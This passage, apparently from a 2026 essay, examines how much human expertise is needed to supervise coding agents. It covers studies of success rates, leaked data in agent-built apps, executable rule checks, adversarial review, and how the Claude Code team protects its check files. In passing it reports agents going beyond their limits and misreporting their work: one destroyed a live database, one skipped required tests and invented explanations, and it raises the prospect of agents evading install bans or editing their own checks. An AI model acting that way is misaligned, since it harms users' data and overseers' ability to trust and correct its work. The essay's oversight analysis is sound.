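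The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

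Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Much of software design falls between the two. Using a queue for the hall's bookings is a choice of approach, so it should count as planning, but an agent may make that choice while writing code. If nobody discusses the queue, the model reading the transcript may not list it as a decision. The percentages also give every decision equal weight. If a secretary made seven small choices about the page and the agent made three about how to store the bookings, the secretary would get credit for 70% of the planning.

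The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. The rating applied only to the task at hand. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and notice the unusual case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner.

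A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
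| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (every other level) |

"Trouble" means strong evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The rates are based on comparisons between sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and also account for whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit.

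Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Much of that difference seems to come from the kinds of task experts choose and the models they use. After Anthropic adjusted for such factors, each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, far less than the raw differences. More output isn't always better, because agents write a lot of unneeded code.

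### Programming jobs and programming knowledge

Anthropic also used a model to infer users' occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and legal or clinical documents, and instructed it not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job. It could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, though Anthropic suggests managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

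If novices succeed half as often as experts but people in other occupations succeed nearly as often as programmers, knowing the problem appears to matter more than having a programming job. Anthropic goes further, writing that "domain expertise, and not coding proficiency" makes people effective with the tool. This complicates the usual claim that agents need a developer to supervise them.

That conclusion depends on treating a person's job as a measure of coding ability. Many scientists write programs every week, and some managers used to be engineers. People who try Claude Code without a software job are also probably more technical than their colleagues. The expertise rating also doesn't separate knowledge of the problem from knowledge of programming, so a novice in this study might lack either or both. When the task is to repair a database, for example, the relevant domain is databases,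 and Anthropic's sample request from an expert shows deep knowledge of a codebase.

A study at ETH Zurich separates them better. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students build small web applications by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, an old model. The students could test their applications but never saw the code. Before building, they tried out a finished sample application, and nearly all explored every feature, so they had a similar chance to learn what the program should do.

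The quality of the finished applications correlated with scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with writing skill (0.29). Adjusting for general reasoning ability lowered these correlations to 0.28 and 0.19, and the one for writing skill was no longer statistically significant. Programming knowledge seems to help even people who can't read the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break problems into parts and describe behaviour precisely. However, the correlations are modest, and every student had taken at least one computer science course, so we can't tell from this study how the village hall's secretary would do.

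A good result can also hide how little its owner understands the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Both used GPT-4.1, another old model. The students had 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses, then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it.

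The agent group built more accurate games but understood them much less. Within that group, students who knew little about web programming built games as accurate as the stronger students' but scored lower on the questions. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group started from better code but did not do much better. By the same pattern, the secretary and the volunteer might get equally good booking pages from an agent, but the secretary would understand the page less when it needed changing.

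### Limits of judging success from transcripts

The elaborate booking page would probably count as a verified success in Anthropic's study, because its five tests pass, the agent could commit the code, and the secretary might write "Perfect, thank you". A needless workaround would count too. Anthropic couldn't observe whether people kept the code, so the success rates measure how often people finished a task, not how well the design suited them.

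The method may even make good supervision look worse than poor supervision. If the volunteer objected to the queue and made the agent start again, the transcript would contain more evidence of failure than that of a secretary who never noticed the queue.

The evidence for expertise also overlaps with the evidence for success. Asking Claude to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and it can also produce the passing test needed to verify a success. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which makes the user look like a novice. Some of the gap between 15% and 33% could therefore come from how the model read the transcripts. Test requests are less likely to explain the gap in partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, but corrections could still contribute to it.

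The comparison is observational, since Anthropic didn't assign people to tasks or control their expertise. The adjustments account for some differences between users, but two tasks with the same subject and estimated value can still differ in difficulty. Anthropic checked the model's classifications against automatic records and a stronger model, but says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

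Anthropic also excluded non-interactive use, in which Claude runs without a person replying between turns, although it makes up a substantial share of activity. The study can therefore compare better and worse supervisors, but it can't compare supervised work with unsupervised work. People in ordinary sessions may do a lot of correcting. *SWE-chat* (2026), the public collection of sessions from which Anthropic took many of its examples, sorts sessions by how the user behaves. In the most common type, the user is an "expert nitpicker" who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work.

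### What supervisors decided

First-hand accounts give a better idea of what such people contribute. Smith, in *Some thoughts after shipping a project 95% written by Claude*, describes building a small Django website as an experiment in leaving as much as possible to the agent. Smith still discussed the plan with Claude first and banned it from adding outside libraries without permission. Smith often had to choose between two plausible solutions, and could tell from experience with similar projects that one was usually better. Smith thinks the choice might otherwise have been guesswork, but didn't ask Claude to compare the options, so Claude might have picked the better ones itself.

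Smith also noticed that the original specification had become a burden, because Claude kept steering the code back towards it after the project had moved away from it. A few weeks after launch, while monitoring the site, Smith saw that a bot was creating 20 to 50 fake accounts a day. The site was working as designed, but Smith knew that a slow rise in unused accounts would eventually lead email providers to distrust its messages.

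It is easier for the secretary to ban new packages than to know when to lift the ban. Around the end of 2025, a software engineer had Claude Opus 4.5 build a service for saving articles to read later. Claude wrote its own text patterns to parse web pages, which caused bugs, so the engineer told it to use a standard parsing library instead. But when an outside tool for changing the database proved faulty, the engineer had Claude write a simple replacement. A blanket rule for or against outside code would have been wrong in one of these cases. The engineer also planned the main data structures and sometimes pushed for simpler designs, but after the first day mostly accepted the code without reading it. Only a few changes later needed fixing or removing.

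Russo (2026), who leads an engineering team at the video company HeyGen, describes a similar division of work there in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*. Russo gives the agent, usually Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the relevant discussions and documents, then works out a plan with it. Russo seldom reads the full plan, but corrects anything unexpected in the summary, makes sure the work comes in pieces small enough to review, and still reads the resulting code changes. In Russo's experience, agents are bad at recognising when old code needs reorganising and tend to add another layer on top.

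All three are experienced programmers, so their accounts are weak evidence of what somebody else could have done. In Tang's *What 1 year of Claude Code taught me*, the missing knowledge was about biology, not programming. Tang, a bioinformatician, was analysing an experiment in which cells made extra copies of a protein that works as part of a group. As a control, other cells made extra copies of a broken version. Tang expected the broken protein to do nothing, but the whole group stopped working.

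The laboratory scientists explained it at once. The broken protein could still join the group, so it took the place of the working one. A programmer reviewing the analysis might have searched for a bug that wasn't there. But Tang doesn't mention asking Claude, and a strong model might well have recognised what Tang calls a textbook mechanism. In interviews with heavy users of Claude, Anthropic found that lack of domain expertise was a bigger barrier to judging its output than lack of time.

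### Medical records on the public internet

People who can't review code sometimes use agents to build important software. In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, Brunner (2026) describes learning at a medical appointment that the practice had made its own patient management system. Somebody there had seen a video about how easy it was to build software with AI. They had a coding agent write the application, imported all their patient data into it and published it on the internet.

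The security firm Red Access found sensitive data exposed by this kind of project, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). One application, made for a hospital, contained summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, patients' complaints and staff schedules. Another, made for a school, contained recordings of lessons and data about students. Some of the exposed applications went offline after the companies involved learned of the problem.

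The hospital's application could work well for the staff and still fail in this way. It lacked effective access control, the part of a program that controls who can see what. A developer would normally ask where the records are stored and who can read them, then try to open one without logging in. That test takes a minute and requires no code reading, but someone has to know to do it.

The same mistake could happen on a smaller scale at the village hall. The secretary's weekly list contains visitors' names and telephone numbers. If the agent puts it at an unprotected address, the secretary will see the list described in the brief and all five tests will pass, but anyone else who finds the address will be able to read it too.

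eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* puts the number of exposed applications at about 5,000, out of roughly 380,000 public sites and other items that Red Access found. That is 1.3%, but it isn't a failure rate for software that holds private data. Many of the 380,000 were probably ordinary web pages that anyone was meant to see. The figures also don't reveal who built the exposed applications, and some of the builders may have been professional developers.

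Programming skill doesn't prevent every disaster. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live system, including a database with years of course data. Lillich, a former operations engineer, approved the plan for Greenhouse without understanding it.

People without programming experience seem to know that agents make mistakes. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals, and found that the three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code but handled its faults differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never checked were non-developers. Non-developers were also more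 likely to give up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code.

People who spent more time coding without AI checked the code more often, and once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for such habits, job category no longer predicted these differences in behaviour. This is another reason to be careful with Anthropic's comparison of occupations. But the survey relies on self-reports, and a professional who reports always checking the code may only glance at it.

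### A developer or somebody who knows the hall

Different mistakes in the booking page call for different knowledge.

| Mistake | What somebody would need to know to catch it |
|---|---|
| The page splits the long evening session into hours | How the hall lets its room |
| The plan assumes hundreds of bookings an hour | How many bookings the hall takes |
| Two people can book Saturday evening at the same moment | How databases handle simultaneous requests |
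| Anyone can open the list of telephone numbers | That private pages need testing without logging in |
| A queue does the work of one database rule | How few bookings there are, and that the rule exists |

The secretary could catch the first mistake by looking at the page, and the second if the plan stated its assumptions in plain language. Catching the third takes technical knowledge, because the page would work correctly whenever the secretary tried it. The secretary could test for the fourth after one sentence of advice. The queue is the hardest to catch, because the secretary doesn't know about the database rule, and an outside developer might assume that the hall had a good reason for wanting a queue.

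The supervisor therefore doesn't have to be a developer, but somebody has to supply some technical knowledge. For a project this small, the best arrangement is probably for the secretary to supervise throughout and the volunteer to spend an hour on the plan and on access to the data. This is a judgement based on the cases above, since none of the studies compares this arrangement with others.

How much technical knowledge a project needs also depends on the harm it could do. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, doubts that agents can replace programmers, but accepts that people needn't read the code of personal tools, proofs of concept or throwaway automation. Ewerlöf recommends spending more time understanding code when failures could affect many users, spread to other systems or go unnoticed. The hall's page is small enough that most faults would cause only embarrassment. Faults involving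 the telephone numbers could do more harm, which is a good reason to have the volunteer look at that part.

### Whether agents will need less expert help

Supervisors already do less than they used to. In September 2025, Russo guided agents closely and compared them to junior engineers. By August 2026, Russo no longer wrote code by hand and spent most of the effort on planning and testing. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, and success rates rose for both software workers and everyone else. Newer models may also make better design choices without help, as Claude Fable 5 did when it chose a small cache over Redis.

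The gap between software workers and others was already small, and it did not change over those seven months. Anthropic says that if expertise began to matter less, this would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgement users now bring. But expertise could continue to matter just as much in usage data even if each job needed less of it. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over the same period. If people respond to better agents by attempting harder projects, experts will always do better on some of the new work, even as simpler jobs such as a booking page become safe to leave to a novice. Researchers could test this by giving novices the same set of briefs with each new generation of models and having experts grade the designs.

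Knowledge of programming will probably become unnecessary sooner than knowledge of the hall. A better model could learn to test every private page without logging in, or to use one database rule instead of a queue. But somebody would still have to tell it how many bookings the hall had, unless it found a record of them.

Hiring at Anthropic partly fits this prediction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to write code. Anthropic is not a typical employer, though, and its managers may be able to assume a high level of technical skill.

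The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, which could eventually make experienced supervisors scarcer if other employers did the same. Using agents may also slow the training of the juniors who are still hired. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a test of understanding, except among people who used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work.

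Even a good supervisor has limited time. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only interactive use. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Some employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

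## Which checks can stand in for expert supervision

The village hall's volunteer may have an hour to review the booking page, but nobody will review all of the agent's later changes. Automatic checks can run on every change. The errors they catch depend on what they compare the agent's work with, which might be a working program, a written rule, a description of the architecture or another model's opinion.

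### An exact reference

*Constrain the Agent, Not the User* (Nadeau, 2026), written for the research group at the software company Autodesk, describes how Nadeau had an agent write an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console so that its games run on a modern computer. The emulator had to reproduce three chips and the bus connecting them, all with exact timing. Nadeau chose the project because it was hard, and expected it to take a year by hand.

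A written specification would have been a poor guide. Nadeau gives the example of an instruction to alert an engineer if a server is down or its response is slow and it is during business hours. The instruction leaves unclear whether a server that goes down at midnight should trigger an alert. The emulator was full of such rules, and one misplaced "and" could freeze a game. Settling them all in prose would probably have taken hundreds of pages.

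Nadeau let the agent query the relevant parts of an older, working implementation, so it could compare the results of each behaviour it wrote with those of the older version. Programmers call such a source of right answers a test oracle. Using this oracle, the agent wrote the code for the sound and graphics chips with minimal supervision.

An oracle can test behaviour that nobody has written down, but it is only reliable where the old program is right. The agents that ported Bun copied an off-by-one error from the Zig version, and an oracle would not have caught it. An oracle also doesn't check how the new program is organised.

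The agent did much worse when Nadeau asked it to explain machine code for the console's 1970s processor, and it made things up. Nadeau then connected it to a debugger so it could test each theory against the emulator's internal state. The explanations improved a lot, but Nadeau later found errors in them because the agent had skipped some of the tests. Only the prompt required the tests, and Nadeau concluded that constraints work better when the harness enforces them.

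Nadeau doesn't name the model or count the remaining errors. In this account, each time the agent got stuck, progress resumed only after Nadeau, the expert, had worked out what to check its work against.

The village hall has no old program, but it may have a paper diary. The agent could enter last year's bookings from the diary into the new page and check that it accepts them all. This would reveal whether the page splits the evening session into hours, but it wouldn't reveal the problem with the queue, since the elaborate design would accept the same bookings as the plain one.

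### Rules that run as code

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that turns the rules in a context file into programs that check the agent's work. The tool splits the file into individual rules and records the headings above each one. A language model then uses the headings to rewrite each rule as a complete instruction, since "Use pytest" has a narrower meaning under "Backend" and "Testing" than it does alone. The model also sorts the rules by what they govern, and the tool generates a suitable check for each.

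| What the rule governs | How the check works | Example from Microsoft's VS Code editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A small program intercepts the command and refuses to run it | Never compile with a certain command |
| The text of the code | A search through the parsed code finds forbidden patterns | Leave out unnecessary brackets |
| The structure of the project | A map of files and imports reveals misplaced files or forbidden links | Put new files only in certain folders |
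| The intent of the code | A language model gives its opinion | Don't use another component's storage to change that component |

When a check fails, the agent gets a message that names the broken rule and often suggests what to do instead. The language model's assessments produce only warnings, because a false alarm could otherwise block good work.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from 12 projects, using checks written with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Compliance was 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt and 88.3% with ContextCov, and the agents' fixes worked just as well. When feedback from a language model replaced the executable checks, compliance was 50.3% and the cost was more than three times as high. This suggests that asking a model whether the rules have been followed is a poor substitute for an expert. The experiment predates Claude Fable 5, and newer models may need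 less enforcement.

Canedo cites a similar result from CodeSpec, a system in which a language model writes programs that check for required parts, the relations between them and the flow of data. On complex tasks, the pass rate was 71.8% with these executable specifications and 43.8% with text specifications. The checks also gave the agent feedback while it worked, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

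At the village hall, a check could block any command that installs a package. An agent could still get around it by copying a library's code directly into the project, and the check would also enforce a ban that no longer suited the hall's needs.

ContextCov deals with agents that disobey clear rules. Sharma excludes vague or missing rules because nobody can enforce them reliably without learning more about what their author wanted. The elaborate booking page breaks no rule in the secretary's brief, so it would pass every check built from that brief.

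### Architecture in writing

Developers can also describe a project's architecture in a document and leave the agent to follow it. Canedo's experiment mainly compared ways of writing such a document. It used five versions with the same content, ranging from ordinary prose to diagrams and definitions in code. Six models each built a task-management system three times from each version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 90 programs out of 10.

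Sonnet 4.6's average scores for the five versions were within 0.17 points of one another, and GPT-5's were within 0.92. For the four weaker models, the gap between the best and worst versions ranged from 0.83 to 2.42 points, although the largest gap came mainly from a single bad combination. Three attempts per version are too few to rank the formats for any one model.

Sonnet 4.6 used the fewest tokens with the prose version, averaging 433,000, compared with 1.06 million for the version with diagrams and a numbered list of constraints. It scored nearly the same with both, 8.42 with prose and 8.50 with the diagrams and list.

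The judge's scores for keeping to the constraints correlated only weakly (0.21) with the automatic checker's results. Each caught violations that the other missed, so a project that relies on only one will miss some.

A document can guide an agent only if it is accurate. In their study of import rules, Ghimire and Damian also checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the context files of 3,346 projects. They couldn't find about 5% of the paths, but after inspecting samples by hand they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors. The figure for READMEs, the introductory files written for people, was 3.5%. When files moved, developers or their agents eventually fixed 61% of the mentions that became outdated, mostly in the same commit as the move.

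The import rules were much less reliable than the descriptions, since older code broke 18% of them from the start. An agent working on such a project will see code that contradicts the context file, and it may reasonably copy that code.

If existing code already breaks a design rule, an automatic check for that rule will fail before the agent has done anything. Somebody still has to decide whether to repair the old code, exempt it or drop the rule. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the violations a tool detected were gone four months later. The architects had often changed their model of the system instead of the code. In some cases they may have given up on enforcing the rule, but in others the rule was probably wrong.

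### The cost of longer instructions

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared how coding agents perform with and without context files, which give them written guidance. It tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no context files and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written one. Agents attempted the tasks with no context file and with one that an agent had generated. For the 138 tasks, they also used the developers' own file.

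Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files also raised them on average.

The extra cost arose partly because the agents followed the instructions. They explored more files and ran more tests, but this didn't help them solve more tasks. Overviews of the project didn't help either. Together with Ghimire and Damian's results, these findings pose a problem for anyone writing a context file, because the descriptions of folders are accurate but of little use, and the rules, which do influence agents, are often untrue.

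The experiment is weaker evidence against context files than it seems, because Gloaguen and colleagues used tests to judge whether an agent had succeeded. If a context file had stopped an agent from adding an unwanted package, the score wouldn't have changed. They consider the files useful for conventions that an agent wouldn't otherwise follow. Other research is mixed, and Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which context files reduced agents' running time and output.

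According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (its built-in instructions) for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Many of the old rules existed to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models. One instructed Claude to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. That was wrong for complicated code that needed more explanation, and it sometimes conflicted with what the user wanted or the project required. Anthropic found requests that contained both an instruction to document the code as appropriate and a ban on comments. Claude could usually work out what the user meant, but this took effort. The new prompt instructs Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding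 code.

This suggests that the newest models don't need most general advice about how to program. Scores stayed about the same without the old rules, so the result doesn't show that the rules did much harm. Even a very good model still needs to be told facts about a particular project that it can't work out by judgement, such as that the hall's hosting company blocks confirmation emails. Anthropic therefore recommends a short context file that leaves out whatever Claude can see for itself and concentrates on the project's "gotchas".

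The length of an instruction doesn't reliably predict its effect. One sentence about ownership greatly changed how often Claude Fable 5.2 merged duplicate code. In SWE-Shield, showing agents the exact constraints that applied produced only a small gain.

People also tend to add rules and forget to remove them. In research that Ghimire and Damian cite, developers changed the rules mainly to correct an agent's mistakes, usually by adding another prohibition. They rated architectural constraints highly important, but their files mostly contained low-level instructions about workflow and formatting. In a separate survey of popular projects, 74% of instructions gave no reason, which makes it hard for a later reader to judge whether a rule still matters.

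### Adversarial review and Anthropic's source control system

In adversarial review, one model tries to find faults in work by another model or another copy of itself. This method doesn't require a rule or reference for each fault, so it can find problems that nobody anticipated. Anthropic relied on it heavily in an ambitious agent-built project in 2026.

A source control system stores every version of a company's code and combines its programmers' changes. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the standard system, couldn't handle that volume, so the company built a replacement called Scion and moved its main code repository to it within five months.

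Newman (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Scion* that only seven people worked on Scion, and that they also built a code review tool and several related systems. A comparable project at Google took a larger team more than four years, though Newman thinks Google's was harder. Scion needs 1/200 of the processing power and memory that Anthropic had been using to run several hundred copies of git's data.

Seven people couldn't have read all that code closely, so the reviewing agents must have done much of the checking. Anthropic's post, as quoted by Willison, calls adversarial review "incredibly effective in many ways" but also "myopic". Claude tended to build too much to handle problems that might never occur, and experienced engineers had to hold it back.

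A likely reason is that reviewing models are told to find faults but not to point out unnecessary guards. They can nearly always describe a failure that the code doesn't handle, and the author can respond by adding a guard. Unless somebody limits which failures matter, each round of review can make the program a little bigger.

Scion's basic design is an example of such a limit. Git gives every user a complete copy of the project so that they can work offline. Anthropic's engineers left this feature out of Scion because the agents that use it are always online. A reviewer who didn't know about that decision could fairly object that Scion fails when the network does, and meeting the objection would bring back much of git's complexity.

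### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Several reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, all five would miss it about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002). If they all missed the same faults, the figure would still be 30%.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, argues that this is a weakness of Anthropic's process, because every reviewer is Claude. On one change from the blogger's own projects, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol had a blind spot of its own and left out the same user-facing instruction in all four runs.

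The blogger therefore has Codex, Grok or Gemini review code after Claude does. Between 20 September and 27 October, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so Claude checked each one before acting on it.

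These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude was running at medium effort, and a second review by Claude might have caught some of the same bugs, so a fair test would compare a second review by a different model with a second review by Claude.

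Still, the reviewers found the kind of fault the hall's secretary would miss, such as private data at an unprotected web address. A second model could well notice that anyone can open the list of visitors' telephone numbers. Unless it knows how few bookings there are, it is less likely to object to the queue and might instead ask for better handling of queue failures.

### How the Claude Code team decides what people read

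Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and the team no longer expects a person to read every change. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) ask what could go wrong with a change and which check is best placed to catch it, instead of asking whether somebody read the code.

Before submitting a change, Claude runs the tests, and another agent reviews the code without seeing the earlier conversation. After submission, several agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the change. A classifier then estimates the change's risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

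Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The parts paddo lists are billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks. A mistake in the updater could stop users from receiving the fix, and an agent that could edit the checks could weaken its own supervision.

Changes that pass go to Anthropic's employees first and reach other users gradually. The team can also switch off new features or reverse changes quickly, so a fault missed in review does less harm.

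From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed about 20% more changes in total, which is still a good result for twice the output. Claude also improved over those months as several new models came out, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the review process.

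The reversal rate mainly measures damage that somebody notices. Teams rarely reverse a change because it is more complicated than necessary, so a low rate doesn't show that the design is good. The hall's queue, for example, might stay in place for years.

The team had its own trouble with excessive review. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. The team now turns past incidents into test cases for the reviewer and accepts a new version only if it scores higher.

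Code review also used to spread knowledge of a program around a team, but automatic review doesn't. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody has a complete mental model of the program. The team's members can presumably still investigate a fault, but the secretary can't, so the hall would lose more from this process than Anthropic does.

### Deciding which constraints to enforce

Automatic checks could catch most of the faults in the hall's booking page, but somebody has to supply something first.

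| Fault | Possible check | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs a calendar package | A block on the installation command | The ban, which is in the brief |
| The page splits the evening session | A replay of last year's diary | The diary |
| Two people book the same evening at once | A test that sends both requests together, or a reviewing agent | The rule against double bookings, which is in the brief |
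| Anyone can open the telephone list | A test that opens the list without logging in | The decision that the list is private |
| A queue does the work of one database rule | A reviewing agent that looks for unneeded parts | The number of bookings, and how much delay or failure the hall can tolerate |

Agents can take over some of this. Ghimire and Damian cite work in which language models turn design rules from developers' discussions into executable tests. An older method, which searches a project's history for likely violations, was right about 54% to 63% of the time on three systems. The language models that extracted SWE-Shield's constraints did much better, though some of those constraints were little more than preferences and may not be worth enforcing.

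Agents can also ask about constraints that nobody has recorded. On another project, Nadeau had to combine several research prototypes with different owners, whose knowledge was scattered across messages and half-remembered conversations. Nadeau set up an agent that asked who it was talking to and then questioned that person about gaps and contradictions, for example whether certain identifiers stayed the same after somebody modified an assembly. The agent found many of the gaps and the researchers filled them, and after several rounds of interviews the team had a usable specification.

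The Claude Code team's classifier decides how much human attention each change needs, but people chose the approval levels and the parts of the code that always need human review. The team scores its reviewer on past incidents, which also reflect human decisions about which failures were serious.

None of this evidence shows an agent choosing a project's constraints well without help. Researchers could test whether agents can do this by giving one a project's history up to a set date, having it choose ten rules to enforce, and asking the maintainers which ones they would keep. The maintainers could also list any important rules the agent left out.

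A better agent would probably do well at the factual part of that test. It could have learned from Anthropic's records that nearly all of Scion's users were agents with a permanent connection. Whether the few human users could do without offline work depended instead on how much inconvenience the company would accept in return for speed. The hall's committee faces a smaller version of the same choice if it has to decide whether an occasional lost booking is worse than a system its volunteer can't repair.
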